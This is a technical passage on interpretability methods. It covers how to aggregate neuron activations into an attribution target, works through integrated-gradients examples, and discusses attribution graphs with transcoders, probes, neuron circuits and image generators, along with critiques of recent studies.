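An attribution method explains one number at a time, but researchers often want to explain many activations together. In an image network, a filter that detects wheels has a neuron at every position, and researchers rarely care about one particular position. In a language model, a unit has one activation per token, so a 40-token sentence gives 40 numbers. A concept may also depend on hundreds of neurons, none of which represents it alone. In all these cases, researchers have to combine the activations into one number before they can apply the method.

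For activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the usual ways to do this are:

$$\text{sum}=\sum_k h_k,\qquad \text{mean}=\frac1n\sum_k h_k,\qquad \text{maximum}=\max_k h_k,\qquad \text{weighted sum}=\sum_k w_kh_k.$$

The $h_k$ can be different neurons, or one neuron at different positions or tokens. A weighted sum of the neurons in a layer is the activation of a direction.

### Sums and means

For a linear attribution method, with $A_i(f)$ as the score of input $i$ when the target is $f$,

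$$A_i\Big(\sum_k w_kh_k\Big)=\sum_k w_k\,A_i(h_k).$$

This holds for the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values, provided every unit has the same baseline. It fails for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals.

Linearity saves a lot of computation, because explaining the sum of 1,024 neurons in a channel takes no more backward passes than explaining one of them.

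But adding up the scores can also make an important input disappear. In the two-unit example, integrated gradients gave $(3,-1)$ for $h_1$ and $(1.5,1)$ for $h_2$, so the scores for $h_1+h_2$ are

$$(3,-1)+(1.5,1)=(4.5,0).$$

On this result $x_2$ seems irrelevant, although it matters to both units. It lowers one and raises the other by the same amount.

The zero attribution to $x_2$ is misleading even for the sum. If $x_2$ were 0 instead of 1, $h_1$ would be 3 and $h_2$ would be 0.5, so the sum would be 3.5 instead of 4.5. Integrated gradients gives zero because $x_2$ lowers the sum by 0.5 in the first half of the path, while $h_2$ is off, and raises it by 0.5 in the second half. Shapley values attribute 4 to $x_1$ and 0.5 to $x_2$.

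Taking the mean instead of the sum halves every score, to $(2.25,0)$. The ranking of the inputs, the signs and the zeros stay the same, so for a single input we can explain either one. The choice matters only when we compare inputs with different numbers of activations, such as a short text and a long one.

### Directions and differences

The weights in a weighted sum determine which contributions cancel. The difference $h_1-h_2$ has scores of $(1.5,-2)$, so $x_2$ is now the more influential input. TruLens' *Quantities of Interest*, another page of that library's documentation, recommends such subtraction for comparing two classes. An explanation of why a model labels a photograph "sedan" may highlight the tires, which any car has, whereas an explanation of "sedan" minus "convertible" might highlight the roof. Subtraction also works for two channels that respond to similar things.

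A probe's score also includes a constant $b$. It is the same at the baseline and at the input, so it contributes nothing to the attribution.

Sparse autoencoder features are harder because they apply a nonlinearity after the weighted sum. Suppose a feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-3)$, which is 1.5 at the input. It stays off for the first 79% of the path, and its scores are about $(1.29,0.21)$. Here $x_2$ gets a positive score because the feature is active only on the last part of the path, where $x_2$ raises the sum. We therefore have to run the attribution on the feature itself, because adding up the scores of its input neurons doesn't give the feature's scores.

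### The maximum

The maximum is a natural target for finding what caused the strongest response anywhere in an image or text, but it is not linear, and its scores can be surprising.

On the path from $(0,0)$ to $(3,1)$, $h_1=2\alpha$ and, once it is on, $h_2=5\alpha-2.5$. The two are equal when

$$2\alpha=5\alpha-2.5,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\tfrac56.$$

For the first five sixths of the path the maximum follows $h_1$, whose gradient is $(1,-1)$. For the last sixth it follows $h_2$, whose gradient is $(1,2)$. Integrated gradients therefore gives

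$$A_1=3\left(\tfrac56\cdot1+\tfrac16\cdot1\right)=3,\qquad A_2=1\left(\tfrac56\cdot(-1)+\tfrac16\cdot2\right)=-\tfrac12.$$

The scores add up to 2.5, the value of the maximum, as completeness requires. But $(3,-0.5)$ differs from the scores for either unit alone. At the input, $h_2$ is the larger unit and $x_2$ raises it, yet $x_2$ has a negative score because the other unit was larger for most of the path.

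The methods also disagree more about maxima than sums. The gradient at the input is $(1,2)$, so a small increase in $x_2$ would raise the maximum, but the Shapley values are $(2.75,-0.25)$. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a similar case, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients credits everything to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

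It is usually simpler to find the position or token where the unit is most active on the actual input and explain only that activation. In the example, that activation is $h_2$, and its scores are $(1.5,1)$. If the question is why $h_2$ was larger than $h_1$, the target should be $h_2-h_1$, whose scores are $(-1.5,2)$.

| Target | Value at baseline | Value at input | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
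|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Mean | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| $h_1-h_2$ | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Maximum | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Sum of the values before the ReLUs | −2.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 1 |

### Choices that change the question

The last row of the table shows how much the scores depend on whether we use the units' values before or after the nonlinearity. Before the ReLUs, $x_2$ has a score of 1 instead of 0, because the lower value of $h_2$ at the baseline, −2.5, is no longer set to 0. Several other choices have effects of this size.

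In most language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attribution for a unit at the fifth token gives every later token a score of zero. If we instead average the unit's activations over a 40-token text, the first token can affect all 40 activations, while the last can affect only one. Early tokens therefore have more chances to get a large score.

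It also isn't obvious which token carries the information. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that models store a summary of a sentence at its period, and information about a person or place at the last token of the name. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the last token, the mean and the maximum for scoring texts on environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum for the other two, so there may be no good default.

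Including only the units above some threshold can break completeness. Suppose we add up only the activations greater than 1. Both units pass at the input, so the target is 4.5. Along the path, each unit's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 when it crosses the threshold, and the gradients don't include these jumps. Integrated gradients therefore gives $(2.4,0.1)$, which adds up to 2.5, and the missing 2 is the sum of the two jumps. The completeness proof by Sundararajan and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes a continuous function. Choosing the active units once, at the actual input, and keeping that set for the whole path fixes the problem.

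Positive and negative activations can cancel in an average. Many language models use activation functions that allow negative values, so a neuron at +2 on one token and −2 on another averages to zero, the same as a neuron that is off throughout. Averaging absolute values gives 2 but hides whether an input made the neuron more positive or more negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so they can't cancel, but their attributions can, as they did for $x_2$. A large sum of activations may also combine units that have opposite effects on the output.

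**Scale.** Multiplying a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but changes the sum of the units. If $h_2$ is rescaled this way, the sum becomes $h_1+10h_2$, which has scores of $(18,9)$, and $x_2$ no longer looks irrelevant. An unweighted sum therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation over a reference dataset removes this dependence, but it magnifies units that hardly vary. Also subtracting each unit's average doesn't change the scores, since it only adds a constant.

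Text length can distort both the mean and the sum of a unit's activations. If a unit reaches 10 on one token and is 0 on the rest, its sum is 10 in any text, but its mean is 1 in a 10-token text and 0.1 in a 100-token text. If a unit stays at 1 on every token, its mean is 1 in both texts, but its sum rises from 10 to 100.

### How software defines the target

Some of these choices are library defaults that users may not notice. Captum explains a slice of neurons as their sum, unless the user supplies a function that computes another number for each input from the layer's activations. One example in the manual sums the neurons whose activations fall in a particular range, which can break completeness if the function reselects the neurons at every step.

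By default, Captum explains the output of the layer the user names. In many networks the ReLU is a separate layer, so the output of a convolutional layer is the value before the ReLU.

TruLens makes the aggregation more explicit by letting the user choose the function that combines a channel's positions. If the user lists several channels, TruLens adds them up. It also offers a target for models that divide an image into two regions, which subtracts the sum of the activations below a threshold from the sum of those above it. If the threshold isn't zero, this target also jumps when an activation crosses it. Like Captum, TruLens lets the user choose whether to read a layer's input or its output.

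Neuron conductance is an exception in Captum, and according to the manual, users should not aggregate units when computing it. The reason is that its formula includes the factor $\partial F/\partial h_k$, the effect of the unit on the output. The output has no derivative with respect to a sum of units, because it depends on each unit separately. With $F=2h_1-h_2$, for example, raising $h_1+h_2$ by 1 raises the output by 2 if the increase comes from $h_1$ and lowers it by 1 if it comes from $h_2$.

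A group's conductance can sensibly be defined as the sum of its neurons' conductances, which is how Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate it for whole filters. For both units together, this gives $(4.5,-3)$, the totals from the earlier conductance table, which add up to the output of 1.5. Captum's source code contains a warning about using custom functions with conductance but doesn't block them. If the function returned $h_1+h_2$, the code would first add the two units' effects on the output, $2-1=1$, and then multiply by the gradient of $h_1+h_2$. That gives $(4.5,0)$, a total of 4.5 instead of 1.5. The result is wrong because multiplying the two sums also pairs the effect of $h_1$ on the output with the inputs' effect on $h_2$, and the effect of $h_2$ on the output with the inputs' effect on $h_1$.

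### Averaging a unit over a text

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used averages to find units that are more active on stories than on other writing. They ran GPT-2-Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 13,530 short passages from 18 genres, from fairy tales to legal contracts. Other language models rated how narrative each passage was, and their ratings agreed closely with human ones. For each neuron and sparse autoencoder feature, the researchers averaged the activation over all the tokens in a passage, leaving out the special token at the start because its activations are extreme. An attention head produces a vector at each token, so for heads they averaged the vector's length, which is never negative.

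They then kept the units whose average had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the ratings. In Llama these included 1,211 features, about 0.1% of the total. Removing those features raised the model's prediction error more on passages that people had rated as more narrative. On 394 separate passages, the correlation between the rise in error and the human rating was 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random features. So using the averages to select features produced a set that matters more for stories than for other text.

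It is much less clear what the individual features respond to. One Gemma feature with a correlation of 0.86 had the description "punctuation and sentence endings", and the researchers found similar descriptions in the other models. Averaging a feature's activation over all the tokens in a passage could produce such a correlation. Each passage has five sentences, so a feature that reaches 10 at every period and 0 elsewhere has a total of 50. Its average is 1 in a passage of 50 tokens and 0.5 in one of 100. If stories have shorter sentences than contracts, this feature will correlate with narrativity without representing anything about stories. The descriptions are machine-written and may be wrong, but the removal test can't show what each feature responds to, because it removed the features as a group.

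An average also doesn't show how a unit's activity is distributed over the text. A mean of 1 over ten tokens can come from an activation of 1 on every token or from an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the rest, as Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*. In the first case the unit may be responding to the topic, and in the second to one word. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that averaging inevitably dilutes the content of a text with several sentences.

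Sometimes this loss is useful. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes in a signal and removes fast ones. The topic and tone of a reply persist across its tokens, while details of individual words average out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the average activations over whole conversation turns. One reply wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. For this reply, the autoencoder's features included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles. An ordinary autoencoder, with each feature summed over the reply, gave features for digits and numerical reasoning but none for the mistake. The researchers picked their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

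But averaging doesn't remove every surface detail. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which also trains autoencoders on averages, describes pooling as preserving both meaning and surface details. The two accounts are compatible if the surviving details are the frequent ones, such as heavy punctuation, which would fit the punctuation features in the study by Liu and colleagues.

The order of averaging and encoding also matters. If a feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h-1)$ and $h$ is 3 on one token and 0 on another, its average activation is 1, but its activation on the average of $h$ is 0.5. Der and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on single tokens had a reconstruction error of 0.162 on tokens and 0.355 on averages. An ordinary feature's activation on an averaged vector is therefore a doubtful target for explanation.

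Even without a ReLU, the maximum over tokens depends on whether we combine the neurons before or after taking it. For example, two neurons might have activations $(2,0)$ on one token and $(0,2)$ on another. The direction with weights $(1,1)$ has an activation of 2 on each token, so its maximum is 2. If we take each neuron's maximum first, we get $(2,2)$, which gives the direction an activation of 4, a value it doesn't have on either token.

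This may help to explain a result in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies how to detect when language models make things up. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings when applied to the raw activations, but better in all twelve when a small trained network processed each token first. For features that are already sparse, the evidence somewhat favors sums. *Latent Terms* (2026) found that sums consistently beat maxima by a small margin in a document-search system, probably because repeated weak activations also carry information. Both studies measured how well each kind of pooling performed on a task, so they provide only indirect evidence about which target is best to explain.

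### Choosing a target and checking it

The target should match the question as literally as possible:

- For one place in the input, explain the unit at that position or token.
- For how much of something is present overall, explain the sum, or the mean if texts differ in length.
- For the strongest response, find where it occurs and explain the unit there.
- For why one unit is more active than another, explain the difference.

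To check an aggregate, calculate the scores of its parts and compare, for each input, the size of the total with the total of the sizes:

$$r_i=\frac{\left|\sum_k w_kA_i(h_k)\right|}{\sum_k\left|w_kA_i(h_k)\right|}.$$

A value of 1 means that the parts agree, and a value near 0 means that they cancel. For the sum in the example, $r_1=4.5/4.5=1$ and $r_2=0/2=0$, so $x_2$ seems irrelevant only because its effects on the parts cancel. For a channel with a thousand positions, dividing the positions into a few regions and treating each region as one part takes less computation, but it hides cancellation inside a region. The ratio also can't detect an input that raises and lowers the same unit at different points on the path. Researchers can find such inputs by changing them and measuring the activation again.

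## Tracing a unit's activation through earlier layers

A map of token scores leaves out the steps between the input and the unit. It may show that "Dallas" drives a feature for Texas, but not whether the word does so directly or through an earlier feature for Texan cities. To find out, researchers split the unit's activation among earlier units as well as input tokens, then split the activation of each earlier unit in the same way. The result is an attribution graph, in which the nodes are tokens and units and each edge measures how much one node contributed to the next.

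*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced both outputs and intermediate features in this way in GPT2-Small. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed tools for drawing and checking attribution graphs of an 18-layer language model. Most graphs since then have ended at a logit, the score a model gives a possible next token. Replacing that logit with a hidden unit is the only change needed for the graph to explain the unit instead.

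### Building the graph

In a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and every attention and MLP step adds its output to it. A transcoder feature reads this vector through a weighted sum. If all the earlier steps were linear, the weighted sum would split neatly into one part per earlier unit. They aren't linear, so researchers choose one prompt and build a model that is linear around it. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, set out the steps for a graph that ends at one internal feature:

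1. Replace each MLP block with its transcoder. The block's output becomes $\sum_s a_s d_s + b + \varepsilon$, where $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $d_s$ is the vector it adds to the stream, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the part that the transcoder got wrong on this prompt.
2. Hold the attention patterns fixed. An attention step decides how much weight each token gives to the others, then mixes their vectors in those proportions. With the proportions fixed, the mixing is linear.
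3. Hold the normalisation fixed. The model rescales the vector before each step, and the rescaling becomes linear if the divisor keeps the value it had on this prompt.
4. Write the target's input as a sum:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}+\text{(tokens)}+\text{(errors)}+c.$$

5. Repeat the calculation for each important source.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little.

The first three steps leave the model's output on the prompt unchanged, because the error term $\varepsilon$ makes up for whatever the transcoder misses. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls $w_{s\to t}$ the virtual weight. It measures how much the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by 1 and the fixed quantities did not change. To compute it, a program runs one backward pass from the target and multiplies the source's vector $d_s$ by the gradient at the place where the source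 writes. A single backward pass gives all the edges into one target (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

The sum equals the target's value before its ReLU. Mazur and colleagues chose this value because it splits exactly into the summed terms and can still be usefully explained when the feature is off.

Suppose a Texas feature is active on "Dallas" in a text about the city's mayor. The numbers here are invented:

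| Source | Activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Feature B | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| The token "Dallas", directly | | | 0.8 |
| Transcoder error | | | 0.3 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 |

Now we repeat the step for A and B. Suppose A's activation of 4 is the sum of 3.5 from "Dallas", 1 from "mayor" and a constant of −0.5, and B's activation of 3 comes entirely from "mayor". "Dallas" then contributes $3.5\times0.5=1.75$ through A and 0.8 directly, for a total of 2.55. "Mayor" contributes 0.5 through A and −0.6 through B, for a total of −0.1.

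These token totals equal the gradient times input scores for the model with everything held fixed. They don't show that "mayor" pushes the target both up and down, because the opposing effects cancel, as scores do in a sum of units.

Building a graph takes one backward pass for each node expanded, and the number of nodes grows quickly. Mazur and colleagues expand the most influential nodes first and stop after 1,000 passes, which takes about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU. Their graphs for image features have around 10,000 nodes, because the same feature counts separately at every position. Adding up the positions leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes, although opposing effects at different positions can cancel in the sum. They then keep the features responsible for 80% of the influence on the target and the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. This removes more than half of the nodes and about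 90% of the edges.

### What the graph leaves out

Transcoder errors appear in the graph as unexplained nodes. In the pruned graphs that Mazur and colleagues built for image features, earlier features accounted for 46% of the target's value (excluding the constant) and the input for 12%. Another 30% came from error nodes, which include the transcoders' mistakes and the branches the search never expanded. Thresholds and pruning removed the rest. Graphs for text features were much more complete, and earlier features accounted for 84% of the target's value.

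Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas", even if it shows that information about Dallas moved to a later token. It leaves out the influence of any feature that only directs attention, however important that feature is.

Letting the gradient pass through the attention pattern helps only partly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) warns that the gradient still underestimates a feature's effect when attention is saturated, meaning that one token already receives nearly all the weight. A small change in the feature then barely changes the pattern, even though removing the feature could change it a lot. Gradients are unreliable for a unit that has levelled off for the same reason. The paper also points out that an attribution graph can't compute the model's output by itself, so it only partly explains the computation.

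### Ending the graph at a probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs that end at a probe's score instead of a logit, a method they call Concept-Targeted Attribution. If a model detects that a quotation is toxic but continues with a harmless word like "removed", a graph for that word's logit wouldn't explain how the model detected the toxicity.

They studied Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with four probes:

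- **Toxicity:** toxic sentences against detoxified versions of the same sentences.
- **Sentiment:** positive against negative film reviews.
- **Reasoning:** questions that need several facts against questions that need one.
- **Truthfulness:** true against false statements, such as which city is a country's capital.

The researchers computed each probe's direction by taking the average last-token activation on 5,000 positive examples and subtracting the average on 5,000 negative ones. They held back a fifth of the examples to measure accuracy. The activation along this direction is the target they trace. For each concept, they chose the layer where the score of positive examples rises most steeply. They reasoned that a probe can be accurate at later layers simply because the residual stream carries the information forward, whereas a steep rise suggests that the model is building the concept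 there.

The graphs use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Ordinary transcoders would need a separate copy of a persistent feature at each layer, which would clutter the graphs.

For the main experiment, the researchers used 50 prompts per concept and built two graphs for each prompt, one ending at the probe score and one at the logit of the next token. They then separately removed the features that appeared only in the probe graph, those only in the logit graph, and those in both. The table gives the probe score after each removal and, in parentheses, the share of prompts on which the model's top token changed. Scores are comparable only within a row.

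| Model and concept | Nothing removed | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
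| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

Toxicity in Gemma is the clearest case. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the output token. Removing about 350 logit-only features changed the token every time but barely affected the score. Palit and colleagues call the pattern a "clean functional double dissociation" and conclude that representing a concept and producing a token rely on circuits that don't overlap causally.

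The first half of that claim is reasonable for toxicity and sentiment in Gemma, but the second half is too strong. Even for toxicity, removing the 166 shared features lowered the score by 66 points, slightly more than the 61 points from removing the probe-only features. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29% and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts, while removing the shared features lowered the score by 93%. The paper acknowledges that truthfulness is a weaker case and suggests that checking facts uses some of the same mechanisms as generation.

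The Llama results are harder to interpret. The truthfulness probe was right on 55% of held-out examples, barely better than guessing, and removing its 11 probe-only features had no effect. The sentiment probe was right on 63%. Removing its features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The paper describes this as a reduction in magnitude, but the score ended up about five times as far from zero, in the positive direction. Removing the shared toxicity features raised the toxicity score. Only the effect of the logit-only features on the token was consistent across all four concepts.

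That effect is also the least surprising part of the experiment, because the logit graph selects features that contribute to the predicted token, and removing several hundred of them at once should often change that token. The experiment has no control that removes an equal number of random features, which would show how much of the effect is due to the selection. Features in layers after the probe can't affect its score, so if the logit-only sets contain many of them, the sets' near-zero effect on the score follows from the order of the layers.

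Two first-layer features in Gemma dominated the toxicity score, each present on about half the prompts. One responded to insults about mental capacity, the other to expletives and slurs. The toxicity probe seems to have learned largely from offensive words, which the toxic versions of the paired training sentences still contain. The paper says that pairing keeps the probe from relying on topical keywords and isolates the intent to harm. Pairing does remove differences in topic, but it doesn't seem to isolate intent from offensive wording.

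The other concepts depended on less obvious features:

- For sentiment, the most informative feature was present on 87 of 100 prompts and equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews in general.
- One reasoning feature appeared in the graphs of 71 prompts that needed reasoning and none that needed only recall. It responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual".
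- For truthfulness, one of the strongest features responded to place names, which fits a dataset full of statements about cities.

Some of these labels are unreliable. The paper describes one truthfulness feature as a detector of newswire-style factual claims in one place and of city names in another.

Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts how accurate the probe is. They took 35 measurements of each graph, such as its density and how far influence concentrates in a few nodes, and trained a model to predict the probe's accuracy at each layer from them. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama. The Llama correlation fell to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero, after they subtracted each concept's average accuracy. The shape of the Llama graphs may therefore show little more than which concepts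 are easy and which are hard.

### Tracing ordinary neurons

Transcoders are expensive to train, and their errors leave gaps in the graph. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace the model's own neurons instead. Their nodes are the neurons inside each MLP block, before the block mixes them into its output. The edge from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ is

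$$A_{s\to t}=v_s\,\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial v_s},$$

where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the two activations. As in the transcoder graphs, attention patterns and normalisation stay fixed while the program computes the derivative. The neuron's activation function also needs a fix. It has the form $x\cdot\sigma(x)$, and the method treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.

Llama's neurons also multiply two numbers, $p$ and $q$. Gradient times input would credit each with $pq$, for a total of $2pq$. The method halves both credits so that the total is $pq$. These rules make it a form of relevance propagation.

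To test which neurons matter, the researchers used sentences in which Llama 3.1 8B must choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "The parents are". They ranked neurons on 300 training pairs for each of four sentence types and tested on 40 new ones. In each test, they fixed every neuron outside the selected set at its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of it, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features required. Integrated gradients required more neurons to preserve as much, and ten backward passes instead of one.

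Arora and colleagues also tested the edges, the part of the method that explains what drives a neuron. They started with the top 1,000 neurons and kept only the strongest edges between them. With about a tenth of the candidate edges, the circuit retained over 80% of the model's preference. This worked best when they stopped the gradient from passing through the intervening MLP blocks, so that each edge measured only one neuron's direct effect on another. They measured the effect on the final verb, not on the neurons' activations, so the result supports the edges as a set without confirming any particular one.

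The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states.

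That fits a two-step account, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. But the account is based on fewer than a tenth of the neurons the method found, and the researchers admit that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Avoiding transcoders removes their reconstruction errors but brings back neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

### Describing what drives each neuron

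To deal with the number of neurons, the same team built an automatic pipeline, described in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). For each neuron in a circuit, ADAG calculates which input tokens drove its activation, using gradient times input with the model's nonlinear parts held fixed. It separately calculates how the neuron affects the possible next tokens. ADAG then groups neurons that are similar in both respects, and a language model writes a description of each group.

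These token scores differ from the usual highlights, which mark the tokens on which a neuron is most active. To see how much the difference matters, the researchers sampled 128 neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 passages that activated each one most. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for the activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of it came from tokens further back. A neuron that is active on "is" may therefore be responding to "Dallas" ten words earlier, and highlighting "is" would not show that.

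ADAG scores a description by having another model use it to predict the token scores. On eight hand-made groups from the Texas circuit, predictions based on the language model's descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. The language model's average is slightly inflated because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts. The differences were large on some groups, with the language model's descriptions scoring higher on the "Dallas" group (0.94 against 0.78) and lower on the group that makes the model under study say "Austin" (0.44 against 0.67).

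When the researchers ran the whole pipeline on the question about Dallas, it produced a group that it labelled "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 97% to 53% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22%.

The researchers also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes led the model to give unsafe medical advice, and found a group of 13 neurons that responded mainly to the word for the medicine. Switching them off raised the rate of unsafe answers from 28% to 88%, so the group seems to help the model answer safely. The share of incoherent answers also rose, from 5% to 21%, which suggests that the neurons do other things as well.

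### Tracing features in image generators

DifFRACT applies transcoder graphs to image generators. These generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. In FLUX.1[schnell], the main model in the study, text and image have separate residual streams that exchange information through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 layers. Each graph explains one feature at a single layer, position and denoising step.

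The researchers built graphs for 20 image features at each of four denoising steps. The share of attribution coming from the text stream fell from 90% at the first step to 5% at the last. FLUX.1[dev] showed much the same shift, while in SD3.5-medium it went only about halfway. Earlier studies had found that the prompt affects image generation mostly in the early steps. The graphs agree with this, as does an experiment in which the researchers suppressed text features for "cat". This removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

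The graphs can also identify features that inhibit a concept. In the graph for a cat feature, the researchers found a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had many negative edges. On dog prompts, suppressing the dog features produced a cat in 1 of 36 images, and reversing the negative feature's effect produced none. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36. The researchers used different strengths in the combined test, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

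Their most careful test concerns objects with a strong typical colour. Asked for a white stop sign, FLUX often draws a red one. In the graph for a feature that represents red, text features associated with stop signs raised it, and features for the requested colour lowered it. The researchers suppressed the red feature together with three others and compared several ways of choosing the three, using 8 prompts with 30 images each:

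| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0% |
| Plus the three most often active with the red feature | 77% | 22% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82% | 14% |

Using the graph to choose features wasn't significantly better at getting the colour right than choosing features that are often active together with the red one, but it destroyed fewer objects. One person, who didn't know which image came from which condition, labelled all the images in this comparison.

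As in the work on neurons, the researchers judged the final output rather than the target feature. If suppressing a source changes the picture, the source matters, but its effect may bypass the target. Suppressing the source and measuring how far the target's activation falls would test the edge between them more directly.

### Reading the weights alone

A much cheaper method needs no prompt at all. If $e_v$ is the vector for token $v$, and $w$ holds the weights with which a sparse autoencoder feature reads the residual stream, the product

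$$w\cdot e_v$$

estimates how strongly token $v$ drives the feature. Computing it for the whole vocabulary and sorting gives the feature's preferred input tokens. A similar product, using the vector that the feature writes, gives the output tokens it makes more likely.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in the two Gemma-2 models met these criteria for output tokens. A language model's classifications of the same token lists closely matched these results for both input and output tokens.

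The evidence that these lists reflect what a feature does is stronger for outputs than for inputs. In 88 to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a clear output meaning changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature did. Liu and Deng note that removing a feature isn't the right way to test which tokens activate it. A researcher would have to change the input tokens and measure the feature's activation.

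In terms of the attribution graph, the input-token list covers only the direct path from a token's vector to the feature. In the invented Texas example, it would count the 0.8 that "Dallas" contributes directly and miss the 1.75 that arrives through feature A. The two methods should therefore agree for early features that respond to one word and its variants. They should differ in at least three situations:

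- The feature is deep in the network and reads mostly what earlier features have written.
- The feature depends on other tokens, as when "bank" activates it only near "river".
- A token would activate the feature but isn't in the prompt. The weights can reveal such a token, whereas a graph covers only the prompt that produced it.

Results from Llama-3.1-8B fit the first two. Liu and Deng found features with coherent input tokens in its early layers, but almost none after the first third of the network. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, ADAG's token scores showed that neurons depended on more distant context from about the fourth layer on. One study examined sparse autoencoder features and the other examined neurons, but both suggest that a list of preferred input tokens explains little beyond the early layers.

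The weights can also help explain why a model attends where it does, which a graph with fixed attention leaves open. Liu and Deng multiplied the vectors that features write by the weights that the next layer uses to decide where to attend, and so identified features that should steer a particular attention head toward a few targets. Removing one of these features changed that head's attention far more than removing a comparable feature, with median ratios from 43 to over 2,000. A researcher whose graph shows information moving from "Dallas" to a later token could use this method to look for the features that directed the model's attention to "Dallas".

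## Recording which natural inputs activate a unit

An attribution explains a unit's activation on one input. To learn what a unit responds to in general, researchers run thousands or millions of ordinary images or texts through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look for what the inputs that activate it most have in common. This method requires no gradients or baseline, and researchers can record every unit in a single pass through the data.

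Recording is most useful when researchers don't yet have a guess about what activates a unit. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activate each neuron in a language model because probing is costly without a likely hypothesis. Recording can also reveal triggers that nobody would have thought to test. For example, one neuron in ResNet50 is activated by both lipstick and wild boars.

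After recording a unit's activations, researchers either examine the inputs that activated it most strongly or compare the activations with labels of what each input contains.

### Reading the top examples

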